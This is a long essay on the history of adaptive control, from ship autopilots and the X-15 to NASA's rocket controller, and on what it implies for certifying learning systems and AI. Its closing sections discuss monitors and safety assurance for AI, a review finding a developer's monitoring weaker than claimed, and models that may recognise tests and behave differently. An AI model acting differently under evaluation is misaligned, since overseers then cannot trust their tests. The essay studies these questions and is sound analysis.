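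Källström compared it with the ship's own PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The score in the table is the variance of the course plus a tenth of the variance of the rudder angle, so lower is better.

| Wind during the adaptive run (metres per second) | Course variation, adaptive | Course variation, PID | Score, adaptive | Score, PID |
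|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 0.26° | 0.25° | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 6–8 | 0.28° | 0.40° | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 17–24 | 0.62° | 1.51° | 3.9 | 6.1 |

The advantage was small in moderate wind but large in the gale. The captain said crews usually had to switch off a conventional autopilot in such weather and steer by hand. However, each comparison rests on a single PID run. The PID controller's settings had been chosen by hand before the trials, and Källström conceded that more careful tuning might have improved its results.

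The adaptive autopilot was worse at turning. It overshot the intended rate of turn and changed course less smoothly, and Källström suggested that a PID controller might be preferable for part of the turn. With one setting, the autopilot occasionally commanded large rudder angles for no apparent reason. This sounds like the bursting that Anderson analysed a decade later, but nobody recorded those runs, so we can't tell. The best parameter values also varied a lot with the weather, which an earlier simulation study had not shown.

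Källström left the autopilot on the ship, and the officers were still satisfied with it after about half a year. Källström, Åström and colleagues later addressed the problem with turning in *Adaptive Autopilots for Tankers* (1979). They used the self-tuning regulator only for steady course-keeping and a separate high-gain controller for turns, and they scheduled the settings by speed. They reported excellent results on three tankers under different loads and weather.

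### What protected these trials?

A stability theorem existed by the time of the *Sea Swift* voyage. Åström reports that Ljung and Wittenmark proved in 1974 that one version of the self-tuning regulator was globally stable, provided that the plant had stable zeros and the designer knew the plant's delay and one of its parameters exactly. The theorem came too late for the ore crusher, and it seems to have played no part on the tanker. Källström experimented with delay settings from two to eight steps and doesn't mention the theorem.

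The trials relied on more practical protections. Engineers in Lund identified a model of the crusher from recorded data and simulated the regulator before connecting it. They connected their computer to the plant through a switch, the plant kept its ordinary controller, and the motor had its own overload cut-out. On the *Sea Swift*, the PID controller was part of the same program, and officers were on the bridge. An error of a few degrees in the open sea also leaves plenty of time to intervene, whereas Adams had 17 seconds between the start of the limit cycle and the break-up.

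The algorithm included some protection. A controller that estimates the plant's gain b has to divide by the estimate, so if the true value is 1 and the estimate is 0.01, the command is 100 times too large. Åström notes that a designer can avoid this by fixing b in advance. When the tanker's rudder reached its limit, the program recorded the angle it had commanded, not the larger one it had calculated, so the estimator did not use a false record.

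The plants being controlled also made adaptation easier. Åström (1987), in *Papermaking*, explains that the disturbances on a paper machine are large enough to provide persistent excitation, so the parameter estimates stay accurate without an artificial test signal. This removes one of the main causes of drift.

These results count against the claim that proof must always come before use. They are weaker evidence that unproven adaptation is generally safe, because nearly all the reports come from the people who developed the method, and failed trials are less likely to be published. Åström does mention several misapplications, most often attempts to adapt a control design that would not have worked even with the right parameters, where a stability proof for the adaptation would not have helped.

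### Products, and tuning on request

By 1981, companies were selling paper-machine controls with self-tuning regulators. The Swedish firm ASEA built a more general product, Novatune, and by 1984 the business had about 30 people. According to Åström, in *Travels in Process Reality*, Novatune worked very well because the people working on it were good, but it was hard to hand over to the ordinary sales and installation staff. Before the controller could tune its own parameters, they had to choose the sampling period and how far ahead it should predict, which took expertise.

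Auto-tuning avoids much of this difficulty by adapting only when an operator asks for it. Åström describes a version that finds the critical gain from a small oscillation, as Honeywell's controller did. A relay replaces the controller for a short time and pushes the plant with a fixed force, d, in one direction or the other depending on the sign of the error. The plant oscillates with some amplitude, A, and

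critical gain ≈ 4d / (πA).

For the simplified aircraft in dense air, a relay that moves the surfaces 1 degree either way would produce an oscillation of 4 degrees per second with a period of 0.4 seconds. The formula gives a critical gain of 0.32, while the exact value is 0.39. The tuner then chooses settings with a suitable margin, switches off the relay and leaves an ordinary PID controller running.

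An auto-tuner measures the critical gain and then moves away from it, whereas the MH-96 stayed there. The controller then stays fixed, so engineers can analyse it as a fixed-gain loop, but someone has to notice when the plant has changed enough to need another test.

### Fast adaptation behind a filter

In 2008, NASA engineers, academics and companies were studying adaptive control for Ares I, a planned rocket for carrying astronauts. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists the proposals, including L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan and three co-authors proposed.

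Fast adaptation tends to produce fast control movements, the problem Dydek found in the X-15 redesign. An L1 controller estimates the unknown effects quickly but passes the correction through a low-pass filter, so only its slower part reaches the actuators. The filter is meant to let designers speed up adaptation without making the control loop fragile.

Specialists dispute how much of the resulting guarantee is due to adaptation. A small calculation shows why. Let the plant be y′ = −y + u + d, where d stands for everything the designer doesn't know, and let r be the command. The controller applies u = r minus the filtered estimate of d. If the adaptation is so fast that the estimate is always up to date, and the filter responds at a rate ω, then

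u = r − ωy + ω × (r − y, added up over time).

This is now an ordinary controller with fixed coefficients. If the actuator responds 0.1 seconds late, the loop becomes unstable when ω exceeds 15.7 per second, the same limit as for the simplified aircraft. Faster adaptation does no harm in this example, but stability now depends on the filter as it did on the gain, so the designer has to choose the filter with the same care.

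### NASA's Adaptive Augmenting Control

NASA eventually put a different method, Adaptive Augmenting Control (AAC), on the Space Launch System, which steers by swivelling its engines, as most rockets do. Engineers expected the rocket's main controller, which is gain-scheduled, to handle all ordinary variations by itself. They added AAC in case their model of the rocket turned out to be badly wrong.

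Such a case had destroyed a Conestoga rocket in 1995. Its controller responded to a bending vibration whose frequency engineers had modelled incorrectly, and the two sustained a limit cycle until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid. VanZwieten and colleagues think that a feature like AAC might have saved the rocket. Its loss also shows that a limit cycle can destroy a vehicle whose controller lacks such adaptation.

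AAC multiplies the main controller's command by a number, k, which is normally 1. VanZwieten and colleagues give a simplified form of the law:

(1/c) × rate of change of k = E − S − (k − 1).

The constant c sets the speed of adaptation. E grows when the rocket fails to follow its reference model, so k rises and the controller responds more strongly. S grows when the engine commands contain fast oscillations, so k falls. The last term pulls k back to 1. For example, if an oscillation holds S at 0.3 while E is zero, k settles at 0.7, then returns to 1 after the oscillation stops.

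VanZwieten and colleagues say that the adaptive controllers of the X-15 and the X-20 (the Dyna-Soar) inspired the spectral damper, the part that calculates S, and they cite Thompson and Welsh's report on the MH-96. One of the colleagues, Jeb Orr, later co-wrote the 2017 analysis of the X-15 accident. The group lists the effects of actuator rate saturation, along with bending and sloshing fuel, among the things that should make k fall.

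In calm flight, though, with no oscillation or tracking error, the MH-96 raised its gain, whereas AAC returns its gain to 1. NASA explicitly required that the adaptation not keep increasing performance to the point of a limit cycle.

The pull towards 1 is a form of leakage, but it moves the gain towards a controller that engineers have already designed and tested, whereas leakage in the earlier example moved it towards an unstable loop.

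NASA also limited k, which in the early version had to stay between 0.5 and 2. Engineers commonly require a rocket's control loop to tolerate a doubling or halving of its gain, a margin of 6 decibels, and these limits keep the adaptation within that margin. The designers also made sure AAC could be switched off.

A large, constant error could have driven k to its upper limit, so engineers added a filter that removes constant errors from E. They also found that k could enter a limit cycle when the law pushed it against its limits, and they used a stronger smoothing filter to reduce this. Adaptation dynamics can therefore cause problems in a design like this, even though they did not cause the X-15's oscillation.

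### Testing came before most of the analysis

AAC took much longer to develop than the MH-96, which flew on the X-15 two and a half years after the Air Force awarded the contract. NASA engineers presented AAC internally in 2011, and it flew on the rocket in 2022.

The first flight tests were in 2013, on a piloted F/A-18 fighter. Its controls made it respond in pitch as slowly as the rocket would, and it flew about a hundred simulated launches. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*, NASA's summary of the experiment, says the test cases were meant to exercise the algorithm fully. They included failures as well as normal launches, in which AAC was supposed to do almost nothing.

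In another set of flights, engineers deliberately made one of the F/A-18's own structural vibrations unstable. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, reports that AAC suppressed it. This test is the most relevant to the X-15 because it involved a real structure and real actuators, but it didn't reproduce the X-15's failure, which depended on rate saturation as well as a structural filter.

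The main stability assessment started only in August 2014 and took two years. NASA's usual methods were not enough because linear analysis leaves out the adaptation, and in ordinary random simulations the main controller worked so well that the adaptation hardly activated. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall were among those who evaluated the rocket's stability with AAC included.

Lyapunov's method covered two of the law's three terms, the increase in gain after a tracking error and the gain's return to 1. Engineers first proved stability for a modified version, then changed the design to match the proof. They knew of no method that could prove stability for the third term, the spectral damper, which has to stop oscillations. They instead used describing functions, which showed how the damper would react to vibrations of different frequencies and helped them find and fix unintended behaviour in rare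 cases.

A different kind of proof can partly compensate for this. It shows that the loop remains stable however k varies between its limits. Testing each fixed value of k isn't enough, because a gain that pulses at the wrong frequency can make an oscillation grow, as it did with the MIT rule. The circle criterion, a theorem from the 1960s, gives a condition that rules this out.

For example, k might be limited to between 0.5 and 2 for the simplified aircraft in dense air. The loop is then stable for any baseline gain below 0.196 if k is constant, and the circle criterion guarantees stability for baseline gains up to about 0.17 even if k varies arbitrarily within those limits. A designer who uses the lower gain limit gives up some performance, but no fault in the adaptation law can then destabilise the loop, provided the limits on k work.

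NASA's engineers applied a version of this criterion to the rocket. The usual form of the criterion assumes that everything in the loop except the varying gain is linear. It does not cover rate-saturated actuators, so engineers need simulations or describing functions to analyze them.

### Which safeguards mattered most?

The Lyapunov proof was useful mainly because it improved the design. If it had contained an error, the limits would still have kept k within a range that engineers had analysed separately. The proof alone would not have been enough, because it did not cover the spectral damper.

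Limits alone are not enough either. In dense air, the MH-96's maximum gain was far above the critical gain. A limit protects the vehicle only if the gains it allows are safe. To show that they are, engineers need good models of the vehicle, but they don't need to understand every detail of the adaptation.

The well-tested baseline controller also reduced the risk, because AAC rarely had to do anything. But this made AAC's benefits harder to demonstrate, so NASA's engineers had to simulate the rocket with and without it in extreme cases, well outside the conditions they expected. On average, AAC let the loop tolerate about 5 decibels more gain, or a factor of 1.8, before it became unstable. The simulations are good evidence for the cases the engineers tried, but they can't cover failures that nobody thought of.

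### Artemis I

The Space Launch System first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, with AAC active from liftoff until the main engines shut down. *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (Sloss, 2023) reports that engineers saw no hardware or software faults in the first data from the eight-minute ascent. NASA had made AAC part of the rocket's standard design, so it was probably also active on the crewed Artemis II, but these early accounts don't establish that.

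During Artemis I, k generally stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, when the two boosters were burning out and their thrust was uneven. Engineers had expected this deviation, and k remained well within the range their simulations had predicted.

After the boosters separated, the roll gain was more active than predicted. VanZwieten and colleagues attribute this to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel. Wall, Russell and colleagues report that a ground firing of the engines had already shown that the steering system neither met its specifications nor behaved as modelled. When engineers added the friction to their simulations, the simulated roll gain also became more active. AAC was therefore responding to a small but real difference between the rocket and the model.

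The flight is good evidence that AAC does no harm on a normal launch. But k never had to change much, so the flight provides little evidence about whether AAC could save a rocket in trouble. Evidence that it could still comes from simulations and tests on the F/A-18.

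## Do controllers and AI systems that learn need proofs before they are used?

Whether a controller needs a proof depends partly on whether it is still learning when people rely on it. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the formula gives good outputs on training data. If engineers then freeze the weights, the network may be hard to understand, but in flight it is a fixed controller, much like a gain schedule, and the same inputs produce the same control movements. A network whose weights keep changing in flight is an adaptive controller and can fail in the ways the MIT rule and its successors did.

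A stability proof for a fixed controller only has to cover the motion of the plant, but if the controller is still learning, the proof must also cover every path its weights might take. The Lyapunov redesign of the MIT rule did this by adding a term for the error in the gain, which was one extra variable. A small network with 10,000 weights adds 10,000 variables to the proof.

### What the FAA and EASA accept

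The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024). It calls a frozen system "learned AI" and one that changes in operation "learning AI". The designer of a learned system can check it before use, and every retrained version has to go through the same process. Nobody can check every version of a learning system, so the FAA wants the assurance to address the learning itself. It warns that such a system could learn something inaccurate in service and get worse, and that this may call for new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

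The FAA called these methods a lower priority and expected them to stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, until after mid-2027. For learned systems in highly critical functions, it thought regulators might agree on methods in three to five years.

Engineers usually trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but nobody can do that for an individual weight in a neural network, even one that no longer learns. The FAA therefore wants companies to start with low-risk functions, experimental aircraft and small drones.

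The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has got further with written rules. Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, further developed the idea of "learning assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a system learned and for showing that it copes with data it has not seen. EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning at the two highest levels of criticality, which in aircraft are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Its first proposed rules, which EASA (2026) dates to 10 November 2025, cover systems that assist people or work with them.

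The draft seems to exclude both systems that keep learning in operation and systems that could fail catastrophically, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a blog about drone regulation. A network that kept adjusting an airliner's pitch control in flight would be excluded for both reasons.

These rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate without a person present. Engineers can do the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the result, so adding reinforcement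 learning does not amount to accepting learning in flight.

Regulators can't simply ask for more test flights instead of proofs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 paper on certifying neural networks, makes the general point that no finite set of tests can cover a large space of inputs. For critical functions, the standard is EASA's "extremely improbable", which 120magl gives as less than once in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

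### Checking a Lyapunov function for a frozen network

One alternative is to train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, freeze both, and have a program check that the function falls everywhere in some region. A very small network, invented for illustration, shows what the check involves. Let the plant be x′ = x + u, which runs away if left alone, and let the controller be

u = 2 − 2 max(0, x + 1) + 2 max(0, x − 1).

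Each "max" is one unit of the network. When x is between −1 and 1, the formula reduces to u = −2x. Outside that range, the control stays at its limit, which is −2 for positive x and 2 for negative x. With V = x², the rate of change V′ is 2x(x + u). Between −1 and 1 this equals −2x², so V falls whenever x is not zero. For x above 1 it equals 2x(x − 2), which is negative only when x is below 2. By symmetry, V also falls between −2 and −1. The plant therefore returns to zero from any start between −2 and 2, which engineers call the region of attraction. If it starts further out, the control is too weak to bring it back, and it moves further and further from zero.

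The proof is complete, but only for the plant in the equation. The table shows how the same controller behaves if the real plant is different.

| Real plant | Starts from which it returns to zero |
|---|---|
| x′ = x + u, as assumed | between −2 and 2 |
| x′ = 1.5x + u | between −1.33 and 1.33 |
| x′ = 2.5x + u | none |
| x′ = x + u, with the control 0.7 seconds late | none, because small oscillations grow |

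Larger networks are harder to check because they have more pieces. A single layer of 50 such units divides a space of three variables into at most about 21,000 pieces. With 12 variables, enough to describe the position, attitude and motion of a rigid aircraft, the limit is about 170 billion. Checking programs can rule out many pieces at once, but the published examples are still small.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) tests a controller on a numerical simulation of a levitated iron ball with three state variables. A program called dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a chosen region, except very close to the target height. There, the Lyapunov function V and its rate of change both approach zero, and a program with finite precision cannot reliably distinguish a small negative number from zero. The designers used a linear analysis for that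 neighbourhood, which gives a time constant of about 0.13 seconds for the small disturbances that decay most slowly. V also fell over an area larger than the proved region, which suggests that the controller works there too but does not prove it, because the ball could move from a point where V falls to one where it rises. The guarantee also depends on how well the recorded data used to design the controller represent the ball.

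Other recent work tries to make the checks easier or the regions larger. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a program to search for states that violate the conditions, and its guarantee holds right up to the target state. The paper also notes that most learning-based controllers have no formal stability guarantee. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), the network's structure ensures V is positive, which leaves fewer conditions to check, and another procedure enlarges the certified region without retraining. The method worked on a path-tracking problem, but the paper leaves systems with more variables to future work.

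The plant model deserves as much attention as the size of the system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The team behind the checking program α,β-CROWN proposed the problem and, to keep the mathematics simple, replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them. This is a sensible way to compare checking programs. As evidence about a drone, however, the proof has the gap that Rohrs and colleagues exposed in 1982, because it does not limit the difference between the drone and the network.

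Engineers can also prove more limited properties than stability. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites Reluplex, the first program of its kind for deep neural networks. Engineers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such properties concern the advice a network gives for a range of inputs, but whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on how they respond to it.

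All these certificates apply to frozen weights. If the controller learns anything afterwards, someone has to run the check again.

### A monitor with a simpler controller behind it

Another approach leaves the learned controller unproved and adds a monitor. The learned controller flies while the aircraft stays within a set of states from which a simple backup controller can recover. If the aircraft gets too close to the edge of that set, the monitor switches to the backup. Engineers need a proof only for the backup and the switch, so in principle the learned controller could keep learning.

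The X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests experimental controllers, has protection of this general kind. If the aircraft exceeds preset limits, the experimental system disengages, and a safety pilot can take over with the ordinary controls. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights with machine-learning software between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock combat against a piloted F-16. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, and they could hardly have worked that quickly if each change had needed its own stability proof. But 21 flights with safety pilots on board provide little evidence about rare failures.

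The FAA lists questions that a designer of such a system should have to answer: whether the monitor's model of danger is correct, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why, if the backup is safe, it isn't used all the time. A good answer to the last question is usually that the backup can do less. It may be able to level the wings and climb away, for example, but not finish the task.

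The other two are harder, and both depend on timing. Suppose the backup is the small controller above, which can recover from any state between −2 and 2. The learned controller's worst failure is to push outwards with the full control of 2. If the handover takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to act by the time x reaches 1.62. With a delay of 0.5 seconds it has to act by 0.43, and with 0.7 seconds no threshold is safe. A slow monitor therefore either acts too late or confines the learned controller to a narrow range of states.

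The X-15 shows another way a monitor can fail. In the earlier incidents, saturation kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation. A separate monitor that measured the movement of the tail surfaces would not have had this weakness. The MH-96 already had a fallback in the fixed-gain channels that ran alongside its adaptive ones. On the last flight, the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began, which is enough time for an automatic switch to detect surfaces moving at top speed and reduce the gain. This might have saved the aircraft, though confirming it would require a simulation of the dive.

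### From adaptive control to AI

Adaptive control and machine learning share some ideas. Annaswamy and Fradkov point to a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues whose title describes reinforcement learning as "direct adaptive optimal control". They also describe Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control. A controller that doesn't know the system it controls has to experiment to learn about it, but it also has to be cautious to keep it stable, and more of one usually means less of the other. Machine learning researchers call the same conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

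The X-15 is still only an analogy for today's AI systems. Most language models are learned AI in the FAA's sense, because their weights don't change between releases. An AI agent that writes notes and rereads them later is harder to classify, because its behaviour can change in service while its weights stay the same. A test of the weights at release may therefore not describe how the agent behaves a month later.

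The best-known argument for requiring proofs before use is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues. They want safety-critical AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees, and their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines acceptable effects. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, since certainty is often unattainable.

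Adaptive control had all three parts by 1980, under other names. The world model was the plant's equations, the specification was that all signals stay bounded and the error goes to zero, and the verifier was Lyapunov's method. The later failures show that a sound verifier is not enough. In the Rohrs simulations, the proof was correct, but the world model left out a fast component. With leakage, the theorem held, but its specification was loose enough to allow motions about 20 times larger than the real ones.

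The history also gives the theory-first side a good argument. Analysis can reveal dangers that testers would find only by luck, and engineers can use the equations to decide where to test. For example, the MIT rule is unstable in a band of command frequencies, which an engineer who tried only steady commands would miss. Similarly, a damper with a structural filter can pass every test with small movements and still drive a large movement.

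Others prefer to put systems into use and correct them along the way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the best way to handle the challenges of deployment was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Much engineering has worked this way, including the self-tuning regulators on paper machines and tankers. Andrew Dickson raises a different objection to requiring proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs are about symbols and that nobody has a model of the physical world good enough to support a strong guarantee against most of the harms people fear from AI.

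Iteration, however, works only if failures are survivable and visible, and someone acts on them. When the autopilot on the *Sea Swift* steered badly, the ship went a few degrees off course, and the officers could see it happen. On the X-15-3, engineers knew about the limit cycles but thought them harmless, and more flights of the same kind would not have changed their minds until one went badly wrong.

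### Proofs are getting cheaper, but models are not

The usual practical objection to requiring proofs, that they take too long, is now much weaker. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version posted on 25 November also passed computer checks, which Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By comparison, general stability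 proofs for adaptive controllers, which fill a few journal articles, came about sixteen years after the first Lyapunov designs.

If proofs of this difficulty are now possible, designers may no longer have to simplify their model of a plant to keep the mathematics manageable. They could include slack linkages, rate limits and filters in the theorem from the start, and prove it again after every design change. A failed attempt would also be useful if it revealed a command that makes the loop unstable. X-15 pilots could have used such a result to learn which commands to avoid.

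But the Riemann hypothesis is entirely about mathematical objects. Once mathematicians agree that the Lean statement means what they intended, there is nothing left to measure. A theorem about an aircraft assumes that the aircraft obeys certain equations, and Lean can check only what follows from that assumption. Honeywell's engineers learned how much slack in the linkages mattered by connecting real ones to a simulator. No one had included in any model that a motor in a wingtip pod would spark in thin air and interfere with the rockets, and a longer proof would not have revealed it.

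The difficulty is greater for an AI agent, whose surroundings include people and other software. Proofs can be very useful for the parts of those surroundings that are fully specified. For instance, a proof that a program can't write outside one folder holds whatever the agent tries, as long as the hardware works and the specification covers every way of writing. But no one has equations, or any other formal description, for what a person does after reading the agent's advice. If proofs become easy to produce, I therefore expect them to improve the barriers around AI systems sooner than they guarantee anything about the systems' effects.

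### What testing has not settled

Those who prefer testing have a comparable problem with evidence. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

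An argument that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as those capabilities grow. A gain that was safe for the X-15 in thin air was dangerous in dense air, even though the controller had not changed, so safe flight at high altitude was no evidence that the descent would be safe. Similarly, a model's good behavior while it was too weak to do much damage is no evidence that a stronger model will be safe. Developers have to gather new evidence for each stronger model, using methods that would reveal a problem if there were one.

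When failures are rare, a good record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before its last flight, the X-15-3 had made 64 flights without a fatal break-up. Even if every flight had been equally dangerous, that record could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 4.6 per cent per flight. AI developers can run many more tests, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often in doubt.

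For a system that can fail quickly and irreversibly, a record of successful use is not enough, and neither is a proof whose model nobody has tested. This doesn't mean engineers must prove the whole learning system stable before using it. NASA never proved the adaptive part of its Space Launch System stable, but it did establish that the rocket's control loop stayed stable as long as the gain was within its limits. The equivalent for AI would be to limit a system to actions whose consequences people can check or reverse, and to relax the limits as evidence accumulates. That is easier for a coding agent in a sandbox than for a system that gives advice.

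Large AI models differ from the MH-96 in several ways, most of them unfavourable to AI. The MH-96 adjusted one gain per axis, and when it failed it oscillated at a known frequency that a simple filter could detect. A large AI model has billions of weights, and there is no agreed signal that its goals or judgement have gone wrong. A false answer can look exactly like a good one. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which an aircraft does not do. Copies of a model can repeat the same mistake in many places at once. But many AI errors leave time for correction, and developers can withdraw or retrain a model, while Adams had seconds. The history of adaptive control is therefore a better guide to how assurance can go wrong than to how likely any particular AI system is to fail.
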